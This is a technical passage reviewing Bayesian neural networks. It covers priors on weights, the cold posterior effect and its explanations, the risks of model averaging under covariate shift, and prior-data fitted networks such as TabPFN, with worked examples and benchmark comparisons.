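Researchers usually give each weight an independent Gaussian prior because it makes computation easy, but it is much harder to tell what this prior implies about the functions the network computes. If every weight and bias in the small network with 256 pixels, 100 hidden ReLU units and three classes has a N(0,1) prior, and every pixel has brightness 1, then the input to each hidden unit has variance 257 and each class score has a standard deviation of about 113. In more than half of the networks drawn from this prior, the scores of any two given classes differ by over 100. A difference of 5 gives odds of about 150 to 1, so nearly every network assigns almost all the probability to one class before it is trained on any data.

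Dividing each weight's variance by the number of inputs to its layer fixes this problem, but others can remain. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew random weights for a 20-layer residual network and gave it the CIFAR-10 training images. A typical draw assigned most of the probability to the same few classes for every image, and a standard rescaling of the variances gave similar results. Wilson and Izmailov found useful structure in an untrained network, so a default prior can combine sensible assumptions with bad ones.

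### Posteriors colder than Bayes' rule

The main evidence that something is wrong comes from changing the posterior's temperature, T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A "cold" posterior has T below 1 and is sharper. At T = 0.1, each example counts as if the dataset contained ten copies of it, and as T approaches zero, the posterior concentrates on the MAP estimate. A "warm" posterior has T above 1 and is more spread out.

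Some researchers apply the power 1/T only to the likelihood. For the line with one observation, y = 2 at x = 1, the ordinary posterior for the slope has mean 1 and variance 0.5. At T = 0.1, tempering both prior and likelihood leaves the mean at 1 and reduces the variance to 0.05. Tempering only the likelihood moves the mean to 1.82 and reduces the variance to 0.09, because the data now outweigh the prior.

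Wenzel and colleagues found that the ordinary posterior of their residual network predicted worse on CIFAR-10 than a single network trained by SGD. Temperatures below 0.1 improved both accuracy and log loss, and even at T = 0.0001 the averaged predictions beat the single network. For a network that classified IMDB film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They named the improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect. They also found that several earlier papers on Bayesian deep learning had used cold posteriors, two of them by accident.

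If the prior, the likelihood and the sampling were all correct, T = 1 would be best on average. It isn't, so at least one of them must be wrong.

### Altered images and clean labels

Wenzel and colleagues trained their image network with data augmentation, which replaces each image with a randomly flipped or shifted copy at every step. In their HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel's code without augmentation, and the cold posterior effect disappeared.

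Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, explain why augmentation has this effect. Suppose each image xᵢ has K possible copies, t₁(xᵢ) to t_K(xᵢ). Since the sampler sees one random copy at a time, the image's contribution to the likelihood is, in the long run,

∏ⱼ p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), w)^(1/K)

When data augmentation makes K copies of each example, each copy counts as only 1/K of an example, so the sampler draws from a warm posterior for the enlarged dataset. Setting the temperature T to 1/K would cancel this. But identical copies would add no information, so counting them together as one example would be correct. The best temperature therefore depends on how much information the copies add. Augmentation doesn't fully explain the cold posterior effect, because Nabarro and colleagues still found it with a valid likelihood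 that averages the network's outputs over the copies.

Label noise offers a second explanation. Researchers can set the noise variance in a regression model, but the usual classification likelihood has no such setting. Kapoor and colleagues consider a prior that treats all possible class probabilities for an image as equally likely. After one observed label, the expected probability of that label is 2/(C + 1) for C classes, or 50% with three classes and 2% with a hundred. Tempering the likelihood raises it to (1 + 1/T)/(C + 1/T), which is 50.5% for a hundred classes at T = 0.01.

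These figures show how the standard model can allow for far more label noise than a dataset contains, but they don't describe a real network's predictions, because its prior isn't uniform and links different images. Datasets such as CIFAR-10 have few wrong labels because people selected the images carefully. Aitchison points out that if the organisers keep an image only when several people agree on its label, the likelihood should be a product with one factor per person. With three people, that has the same effect as tempering the likelihood at T = 1/3.

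Instead of changing the temperature, Kapoor and colleagues then added a prior that favours confident predictions on the training images, whichever class the network chooses. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the standard model did best at T = 0.001, whereas the new one did about equally well at every temperature, including T = 1. This is strong evidence that misjudging the label noise caused much of the effect there. The same prior could be harmful on a small set of medical scans if doctors often disagree about the diagnosis.

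### Is the prior or the sampler to blame?

Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler on small networks with data generated from the assumed prior, for which T = 1 should be best. T = 1 did perform best, and the results agreed closely with HMC. These networks had at most three layers of ten units each, so the test is little evidence of how the sampler behaves on a 20-layer network. On CIFAR-10, cold posteriors remained better for every batch size and prior variance they tried, but these experiments used data augmentation.

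The film review result is harder to explain, since that experiment used no augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the same type of network and found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures tested. However, they used a prior variance of 1/40 where Wenzel and colleagues used 1, so either the prior or the sampler could account for the disagreement. Changing the shape of the prior made little difference in the HMC runs. Accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic prior, which allows more large weights.

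*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares four prior families across seven approximate inference methods, using three image datasets without augmentation and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Within each method, the four priors gave nearly the same accuracy at each temperature, but the choice of method mattered much more. Two variational methods with independent weights showed a strong cold posterior effect and had the lowest accuracy even at their best temperatures. Methods that train a group of networks together and push them apart were less sensitive to temperature and often matched or beat SGD.

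Cheng and colleagues cite recent work showing that variational methods with independent weights can overestimate the variance of predictions. The earlier example of y = w₁ + w₂ + noise with 100 observations shows how this happens. The exact posterior variance of w₁ + w₂ is 0.0100, but the independent approximation gives 0.0198, even though it makes the variance of each weight far too small. Setting T to 0.5 halves the approximate variance to 0.0099, close to the exact value. The prior and likelihood are both correct here, and the cold posterior compensates for poor inference.

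The study doesn't show that priors are unimportant, because Cheng and colleagues kept the scale of each prior fixed, tested only simple priors on individual weights, and used full-size datasets, where the prior has the least influence. An earlier sampling study by Fortuin and colleagues found that priors allowing more large weights reduced the effect in fully connected networks but not in convolutional ones.

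### A sign of underfitting

Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, connects these explanations through the fit to the training data. Let λ = 1/T be the power applied to the likelihood alone, and let angle brackets denote an average over the tempered posterior. Then

d/dλ ⟨−log p(D | w)⟩ = −Var[log p(D | w)]

Sharpening the posterior never worsens the average training loss, because a variance can't be negative. If sharpening also improves predictions on new data, the ordinary posterior fits the training data too loosely. Zhang therefore concludes that a cold posterior effect implies underfitting.

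Under this definition, every cold posterior effect of this kind counts as underfitting, so the result doesn't identify the cause. It does suggest some candidates, since a prior that is too narrow, a likelihood that overstates the noise and a network that is too small can all cause underfitting. Zhang also found the effect in linear regression with exact inference, so it can occur without sampling error. When the model overstated the noise, the effect was much stronger with 5 data points than with 50.

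Zhang found a weaker effect in larger networks, while Wenzel and colleagues found a stronger one. Zhang suggests that the results differ because Wenzel and colleagues tempered the prior as well as the likelihood, which strengthens the penalty on large weights along with the influence of the data.

Zhang also proves that a tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different model. For a classifier, the new likelihood raises each class probability to the power λ and rescales them to add up to 1. With λ = 2, a prediction of 80% becomes 94%. The new prior is the old one multiplied, for each training input, by the sum of the raised probabilities before rescaling. With λ = 2, this sum is 0.68 for an 80–20 prediction and 0.50 for a 50–50 one, so the new prior favours weights that give confident predictions.

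On this view, cooling the posterior corrects the model without breaking Bayes' rule. But the new prior depends on the training inputs, and researchers normally choose the temperature T by checking predictions on held-out data. The predictions still use the original likelihood, which doesn't match the model whose posterior supplies the weights.

### When the posterior should be softer

Statisticians had used temperature for the opposite purpose. Grünwald and van Ommen showed in 2017 that standard Bayesian regression can go wrong when the model is misspecified, and that tempering the likelihood with a temperature above 1 can fix the problem. Wenzel and colleagues note that this slows the concentration of the posterior.

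The line with one observation shows why the right temperature can be below or above 1. Tempering a Gaussian likelihood at temperature T gives the same posterior as multiplying the assumed noise variance by T. The assumed variance here is 1. If the true variance is 0.1, the correct posterior mean for the slope is 1.82, and tempering the likelihood at T = 0.1 gives the correct posterior. If the true variance is 10, the correct mean is 0.18, and the right temperature is 10. Zhang found that warm posteriors predicted better in linear regression when the assumed noise was too low.

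A temperature that works for carefully labelled photographs may not suit a small set of noisy laboratory measurements. Tuning it on the new data requires a validation set, which is unreliable when only 30 examples can be held out.

Direct evidence on small datasets is mixed. When Wenzel and colleagues reduced the number of CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary posterior's predictions worsened gradually, while the SGD network's log loss rose sharply. When they reduced the number of film reviews, the ordinary posterior deteriorated faster than SGD. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites a proof that, under several conditions including a large sample, tempering doesn't affect predictions. It then tests temperature on agents that learn simple video games by trial and error and so begin with very little data. Averaged over 50 runs, scores were clearly better at lower temperatures. But the agent's uncertainty also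 determines which actions it tries, so the result may not apply to ordinary prediction.

### Weights that the data never touch

A prior can also cause trouble when new inputs differ from the training inputs. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) trained networks on MNIST, where some pixels near the edges are black in every image. The weights attached to those pixels always multiply zero, so the data give no information about them and their posterior equals their prior. The MAP estimate sets them to zero, where the prior density is highest.

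The difference appears when such a pixel lights up. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 1 from the other pixels, and a pixel that was always black now has brightness 3. Under the MAP estimate, the unit's output stays at 1. If the pixel's weight has a N(0,1) posterior, the average output rises to 1.76, because ReLU replaces negative values with 0. In a linear model, the pixel's positive and negative contributions would cancel, so the average would stay at 1 and only the uncertainty would increase.

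On clean test digits, a fully connected network scored 98.2% with HMC and 98.5% with the MAP estimate. On images with added Gaussian noise, HMC scored 43.2% and MAP 70.6%. Variational inference with independent weights scored 62.5%, so HMC gave worse predictions even though it approximates the posterior more accurately. Deep ensembles also did better than HMC on most types of corruption, since each member is close to a MAP estimate. Cold posteriors helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average.

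The same problem can arise without corrupted images if the training set is small enough. If the training images don't vary in some direction, they leave a combination of weights undetermined. For 150 images of 256 pixels, each first-layer unit has 256 weights and a bias. The images can constrain at most 150 independent combinations of these 257 numbers, so at least 107 combinations keep their prior. New images from the same source will usually vary in some of the directions in which the training images didn't.

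Izmailov and colleagues tested this with small samples of MNIST digits:

| Training images | MAP accuracy | HMC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

This result contradicts the expectation that Bayesian averaging helps most when data is scarcest. It may still be consistent with sampling's good results on small regression tables, because those tables have far more rows than columns and leave few input directions that the data don't cover. The comparison covers one dataset and one architecture and measures only accuracy. HMC may have given more cautious probabilities than the MAP estimate, which log loss would have shown.

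The researchers proposed a partial fix, a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This prior made HMC competitive with deep ensembles on many corrupted images, but they didn't report testing it on the 50-digit problem. The prior didn't help when ten pixels revealed the class during training but not in the test. On that task, a convolutional network with Bayesian averaging scored about 64% under either prior, compared with 49% for MAP and 73% for a deep ensemble. Bayesian averaging therefore doesn't always do worse than a point estimate on shifted inputs.

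### The unstated prior of gradient training

The MAP estimate did well with 50 digits because it ignored pixels that were blank in every training image. Ignoring them is also an assumption, and it happened to suit the task. It comes from weight decay, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior and shrinks the weights on those pixels toward zero. Without weight decay, those weights receive no gradient and keep their random starting values, so an unfamiliar pixel can disturb the prediction much as it does under HMC.

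Some errors also show up in a posterior but not in a point estimate. Raising the whole posterior to a power changes its width but not the location of its peak, so the MAP weights are the same at every temperature. A researcher who uses them may not notice that the model's noise level is too high. The likelihood's success with SGD is weak evidence that the posterior has the right width, although Wenzel and colleagues cited that success to argue that the likelihood was probably not at fault.

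They also tested whether SGD's advantage comes from its initial weights. They trained a network with SGD, ran the sampler from there for 500 passes through the data, and then switched back to SGD. The network recovered its original accuracy, so sampling hadn't destroyed whatever makes SGD work. Evidently, the assumptions behind gradient training don't all come from the initial weights, which makes them hard to write down or change.

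### Priors set directly on functions

A researcher can inspect a prior by drawing functions from it before seeing any data, as Wenzel and colleagues did, and can then choose the prior by how those functions behave. With a Gaussian process, the researcher can do this directly by setting the length-scale. For a neural network, the researcher can specify a Gaussian process and then adjust the prior on the weights until networks drawn from it produce similar functions. Izmailov and colleagues mention a prior inspired by Gaussian processes that Tran and colleagues proposed in 2020. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that priors of this kind might matter more than the simple ones they compared.

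To choose a good prior, someone has to know which functions are plausible. This may be feasible for a laboratory measurement that varies smoothly with temperature. It is much harder for images, because moving a digit by one pixel changes many brightness values but not the digit's class. Researchers can also learn a prior from other datasets if suitable ones exist.

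## Do models pretrained on other data remove the need for Bayesian inference?

Pretraining on other data serves much of the purpose that the Bayesian prior had in the 2013 proposal, and some pretrained models perform approximate Bayesian inference themselves. Someone with 150 labelled examples today would often start from a pretrained model instead of training a network from scratch. For images and text, that usually means fine-tuning a network already trained on a large collection. For tables of numbers and categories, the model may be a prior-data fitted network (PFN), which is usually pretrained only on synthetic data.

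### Training on synthetic datasets

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced PFNs in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. The researcher first writes a program that generates random datasets. For example, the program might draw random weights for a small network, draw random inputs and run the network to get the outputs. This program is the prior, because it determines which relationships between inputs and outputs are common and which are rare. Training then repeats four steps:

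1. Draw a new dataset from the prior.
2. Hide the labels of some of its examples.
3. Give a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) the other examples and the inputs of the hidden ones, and let it assign probabilities to the hidden labels.
4. Take one SGD step to reduce the log loss on those labels.

To predict on real data, the user gives the trained network the labelled examples and a new input. The network returns its prediction in a single pass, without changing its weights.

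The coin with a uniform prior on its bias shows why this procedure leads to Bayesian predictions. Suppose every synthetic dataset has one visible toss and one hidden toss. When the visible toss is heads, the hidden one is also heads two-thirds of the time, because coins biased towards heads produce more of these datasets. The log loss is lowest when the network's probability matches that frequency, so the network learns to assign heads a probability of 2/3. This is the Bayesian prediction after one head, although the network never calculates a posterior for the bias.

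The earlier optimality proof extends this to any prior. The synthetic datasets are tasks drawn from the prior, so the posterior predictive distribution has the lowest expected training loss. SGD still produces only a point estimate of the transformer's weights, but the transformer with those weights approximately averages over all the functions in the prior.

A PFN needs only samples from the prior, whereas MCMC needs a formula for the posterior density up to a constant. Müller and colleagues checked their networks against Gaussian processes. With a fixed kernel, the predictions were very close to the known exact answer for up to 2,000 examples. With unknown kernel settings, the PFN came closer to the posterior predictive distribution than two standard approximations and was over 200 times faster, not counting pretraining. With a simple prior for handwriting, a PFN could also learn to recognise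 characters in Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, from a few examples.

### How a transformer could compute the answer

Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) prove in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* that a transformer with suitable weights can compute a Gaussian process's predictive mean and variance. Each layer takes one step of an iterative calculation. For a single observation v with kernel value 1 and noise variance σ², the step is

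u ← u + η[(v − u) − σ²u]

With v = 2, σ² = 1 and η = 1/4, the estimate u goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and each layer halves its distance from the exact posterior mean of 1. For several observations, the term v − u becomes a kernel-weighted sum over the examples, which is the kind of sum that a transformer's attention layers compute.

The same weights can fail on a larger dataset. With ten observations of 2 at the same input, the sum is ten times as large, and each layer multiplies the error by −1.75 instead of halving it. Attention that takes a weighted average instead of a sum avoids this. Kang and colleagues prove that such normalisation is essential for datasets larger than those used in pretraining, and that much larger datasets remain difficult even with it, although extra layers help.

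Their proof establishes what a transformer can represent but doesn't show what SGD finds. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a pretrained transformer's answers with the exact Bayesian answers on problems where the prior contains only two, five or ten possibilities, and reports that they were remarkably close.

### TabPFN from 1,000 rows to a million

TabPFN, the best-known PFN, predicts one column of a table from the others. Its synthetic datasets come largely from random causal graphs. To make such a dataset, a program draws a graph, gives each node a random function of the nodes leading into it, and passes noise through the graph. Some nodes become columns of the table and another becomes the label. The limits below come from *TabPFN-3* (2026) and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), both by Prior Labs, the company that now develops the model.

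| Version | Year | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

The first version handled only classification with clean numerical data. The second, which Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, added support for regression, categorical data, missing values and outliers. According to Prior Labs, this version was the first pretrained model for tables to outperform tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and had been the default method for tables for decades.

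TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. It beat AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models, by 130 Elo points in a fifth of the time. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 68% of comparisons. A slower variant won on 96% of the test splits against the best method that wasn't a pretrained model for tables, but on only 57% against the best rival pretrained model.

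Gradient-trained networks still lead in some settings. On BeyondArena, a second benchmark, ensembles of tuned fully connected networks did best on large datasets, on groups missing from the training data, such as patients from a new hospital, and on data from a later period. When Prior Labs excluded tables with over 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of the other methods on both the missing groups and the later data.

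These results come from the developers. TabPFN-3 learned only from synthetic data, so it can't have memorised the test tables, but developers can adapt the synthetic prior to the kinds of data that benchmarks contain. Prior Labs tuned the TabPFN-3.5 prior towards wide tables, grouped data and columns with many categories. TabArena also provides little evidence about very small datasets, since the smallest of the 30 classification tables that Hülskamp and colleagues took from it has about 500 training rows.

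### Tests by other researchers

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-3 with tuned methods on 14 datasets for predicting which borrowers default and seven for predicting how much lenders lose when they do. Default predictions were measured by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random non-defaulter. TabPFN-3 scored 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, the best conventional method. For losses, TabPFN-3 explained 53.7% of the variance, compared with 48.7% for CatBoost. The original TabPFN was among the weakest methods for predicting defaults, so pretraining alone doesn't guarantee good results.

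Baesens and colleagues also varied the number of examples within the same problems, using default settings for every method. The table shows the share of variance explained for losses and AUC for defaults. The sizes include the test examples.

| Task | Examples | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 130 | 44.9% | 32.5% |
| Losses | 4,600 | 57.6% | 55.0% |
| Defaults | 750 | 0.700 | 0.677 |
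| Defaults | 30,000 | 0.763 | 0.754 |

The pretrained model's advantage grew as data became scarcer. With 130 examples, a linear regression explained only 16.9% of the variance in losses. The results for defaults were noisy in the smallest samples. All the small samples were drawn from larger portfolios, which may differ from portfolios that are naturally small.

TabPFN-3's probabilities were less satisfactory because they underestimated the overall default rate on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Logistic regression was off by less than 0.1 points on average. A bank that only ranks applicants could ignore this error, but one that estimates its total losses would have to correct it.

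The comparison with Gaussian processes uses datasets closer to the small ones that Damianou and Lawrence had in mind. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested TabPFN-2.5 against Gaussian processes with one set of default settings. The table gives the median error over 20 training sets, divided by the standard deviation of the outputs. The first three problems are known formulas with very little added noise, and the last two use real benchmark data.

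| Problem | Inputs | Training points | Gaussian process | TabPFN-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 10 | 100 | 0.011 | 0.512 |
| Griewank | 10 | 400 | 0.007 | 0.100 |
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 0.174 | 0.419 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 100 | 0.459 | 0.379 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 400 | 0.337 | 0.105 |
| Pumadyn | 32 | 320 | 0.206 | 0.257 |
| Elevators | 18 | 180 | 0.381 | 0.336 |

With ten training points per input, the Gaussian process had lower error than TabPFN in 21 of the 28 settings based on formulas. With forty, TabPFN did better in most of them. The Gaussian process did extremely well when its kernel suited the function, as with Griewank, and changing the kernel greatly improved its results on Rosenbrock. A well-chosen explicit prior can therefore beat a very broad learned one on a small dataset.

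The models sometimes ranked differently on uncertainty than on error. On the buckling problem with 40 points, TabPFN's error was more than twice the Gaussian process's, but its 95% intervals scored much better. The Gaussian process gave very narrow intervals that often missed the true value.

### Prior, context and amortisation error

To explain such failures, Hülskamp and colleagues divide a PFN's excess loss into three parts. Context error remains even with exact Bayesian inference, because a few examples leave the task uncertain. Prior error arises because real tasks differ from the synthetic ones. Amortisation error is the network's failure to match the posterior predictive distribution of its own prior. The name refers to doing most of the computation for inference once, during pretraining, and reusing the result for all later datasets.

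The line with one observation, at x = 1, illustrates the sizes of these errors. Suppose a PFN was pretrained on slopes drawn from N(0,1) and has to predict at x = 3. Even the exact posterior predictive distribution has an average log loss 0.85 nats higher than a prediction made knowing the slope. This excess is the context error. If the network gets the mean right but gives a variance of 4 instead of 5.5, it adds 0.03 nats of amortisation error. If real slopes have a standard deviation of 5, the exact prediction's average excess rises to 5.76 nats, and the additional 4.91 nats are prior error. More pretraining on the same prior can reduce only the amortisation error.

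Hülskamp and colleagues measured the amortisation error directly on a prior simple enough for accurate sampling. They trained TabICLv2, an open PFN for tables, on labels generated by random networks with two small hidden layers. As a reference, they ran 24 MCMC chains of 60,000 steps each for every test task. The PFN's log loss was only slightly worse than the reference's for dataset sizes from 4 to 4,096. The gap depended on which dataset sizes had been common in pretraining.

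Most of the error came from a few inputs near the boundary between the two classes. A tenth of the inputs accounted for about 60% or more of the error with 64 examples, and over 80% with 1,024 or more. When the researchers multiplied the input features by up to three, the PFN's gap from the reference widened, even though the posterior predictive distribution under the PFN's prior was still the right answer.

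In a regression version, the gap came almost entirely from tasks with little noise. On these tasks, the posterior narrows quickly as data arrive, but the PFN's predictions were less accurate and its error bars wider than they should have been. Johnson and colleagues saw similar behaviour in TabPFN-2.5, whose error often stayed above the noise level on nearly noiseless functions.

### Why ensembles helped and sampling hardly did

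Nobody can compute an accurate reference posterior under the priors used to train current PFNs. These priors generate random graphs with hidden nodes, discrete columns and a varying number of parameters, which rules out standard MCMC. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore trained several PFNs independently and measured how much they disagreed. Their disagreement reveals only part of the amortisation error, because the networks may share mistakes.

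More synthetic data didn't eliminate the disagreement. The error from using a finite number of pretraining datasets fell roughly in inverse proportion to that number. But beyond about 10,000 datasets, the share of test examples on which two small TabICLv2 networks chose different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Increasing the number of weights from 1.5 million to 9 million also reduced disagreement only slowly.

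On 30 classification datasets, ensembles of four or eight PFNs improved the average log probability by 1.7% to 3.1% over a single member. Starting MCMC chains from the ensemble members added at most 0.42% with the better of two samplers and gave no reliable gain with the other. A variational posterior over the weights improved a single network by 0.2% to 2.5% on datasets within the pretraining size range, but not on larger ones.

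The benefit persisted in full-size models, where an ensemble of eight improved on its average member on all 51 TabArena datasets tested, but the gains were small. On a larger collection of 170 classification datasets, the ensemble raised the average log probability from −0.362 to −0.359 and needed eight times as much computation to make predictions. An ensemble of four gave about 85% of the gain.

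This differs from the result on the small regression tables, where sampling clearly beat deep ensembles, because those networks learned directly from a few hundred rows and their weights had to represent all the uncertainty about the task. A PFN already includes that uncertainty in its output. Its weights are uncertain only because separate pretraining runs reach different solutions, and an ensemble covers those differences better than chains that stay near one solution. Fortini and colleagues have called averaging over a PFN's weights a "category error", because the weights don't describe the user's task. Hülskamp and colleagues reply that there are two separate uncertainties, one about the task and one about the predictor.

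Disagreement may also help warn users about unfamiliar data. The median divergence between full-size networks was 0.0043 nats on datasets that didn't fit the synthetic prior and 0.0011 on those that did. The networks chose different classes on 2.2% and 1.0% of examples, respectively, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Pretrained weights as a prior

Fine-tuning lets a network keep what it learned in pretraining where the new data don't fully determine the weights. In the earlier model with two identical inputs, suppose pretraining ended at weights (2, 0) and the new data require the weights to add up to 3. Gradient descent changes both weights equally and stops at (2.5, 0.5). This is the solution closest to the pretrained weights. It is also the posterior mean for noiseless data under a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights with equal variances. Fine-tuning can therefore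 act like inference with an informative prior, but it returns only one set of weights.

*Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) builds an explicit prior from pretraining. The method continues pretraining for a few more passes through the original data and records how the weights vary. The mean and covariance of the recorded weights define a Gaussian prior for the new task. The covariance shows which combinations of weights can change without much loss of performance on the original task. The starting weights alone don't contain this information. New layers, such as the one that outputs the new classes, get a zero-centred prior.

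The prior also has to become wider, because certainty about the old task doesn't imply certainty about the new one. Suppose pretraining gives a slope a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.01, and the new task provides one observation, y = 3 at x = 1, with noise variance 1. With this prior, the observation moves the estimate only from 2 to 2.01. If the prior variance is multiplied by 100, the estimate moves to 2.5.

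Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels and then adapted to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Moving the weights along the five main directions of the learned covariance raised the test loss on CIFAR-10 much less than moving them in random directions. On CIFAR-100, a prior with the learned covariance consistently gave better accuracy than one with the same mean but equal variance in every direction, and averaging over samples from the posterior improved accuracy further. A prior that was too narrow did more harm than one that was too wide.

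They held out examples from the new task to choose the multiplier, which is a serious loss of training data with only 150 labels. Harvey and colleagues' reweighted variational objective sets the prior's strength for fine-tuning without held-out examples, but it counts the same data many times.

### Low-rank adaptation of large models

Sampling every weight of a large language model is impractical. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns only a correction:

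W = W₀ + ABᵀ

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and A and B have eight columns each, fine-tuning adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A Bayesian version infers a posterior over A and B and averages over the resulting corrections. It can't represent uncertainty about W₀, so any mistakes that these corrections can't undo remain in every model in the average.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, cite three Bayesian versions of LoRA from 2024 but use the low-rank idea differently. They set the whole weight matrix W to ABᵀ and train it from scratch, with an approximate posterior that treats all entries of A and B as independent. The weights in W can still be correlated because they share these entries. For example, if A and B have one column each, two weights in the same row are a₁b₁ and a₁b₂, so uncertainty about a₁ affects both.

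The low-rank networks often predicted better than Bayesian networks with independent weights, and used up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five ordinary networks. The ensembles sometimes had better log probabilities on ordinary test data. These results support low-rank posteriors as an approximation that needs few parameters, but they are only indirect evidence for Bayesian fine-tuning, where the pretrained matrix already determines most of the model's behaviour.

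Language models can also learn from a few labelled examples in the prompt without changing their weights, but that doesn't make their predictions Bayesian. When a Bayesian model adds outcomes drawn from its own predictions to the data, its predictions must stay the same on average. For example, after one head, the flexible coin model gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2, so the average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 2/3. Hülskamp and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues that found violations of this rule in large language models.

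### Averaging over architectures without ranking them

TabPFN doesn't report a marginal likelihood. Johnson and colleagues point out that users of a Gaussian process can examine its log marginal likelihood and fitted settings, then change the kernel if it seems unsuitable. TabPFN also doesn't separate noise from uncertainty about the function. When Johnson and colleagues adjusted TabPFN's settings, its predictions didn't improve meaningfully.

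A PFN can still take several architectures into account. Suppose half of the synthetic datasets come from fair coins and half from coins with a uniformly distributed bias. For the ten tosses with six heads, the ideal network predicts heads with a probability of 0.53, the same average over both models as before. This prediction implicitly weights the fair coin by its posterior probability of 69%, but the output doesn't include that figure. Müller and colleagues trained a PFN using a prior over neural networks with different architectures, and report that it outperformed all their baselines on a large benchmark of small tables. The user didn't have to choose a network depth, but also didn't learn which depth the data favoured.

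In principle, a user could approximate the log marginal likelihood under a PFN's synthetic prior by giving the PFN the examples one at a time and adding up the log probabilities it assigns to the labels. This works if the inputs alone provide no information about the function. Comparing one hidden layer with five would require a separate PFN for each depth, and small errors in 150 successive predictions could add up to several nats.

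Fine-tuning doesn't rank models either. A pretrained network's depth is already fixed, and two networks pretrained on different datasets differ in much more than depth. Someone choosing between them with 150 labels would normally use cross-validation, whose estimates would have the same large errors as before.
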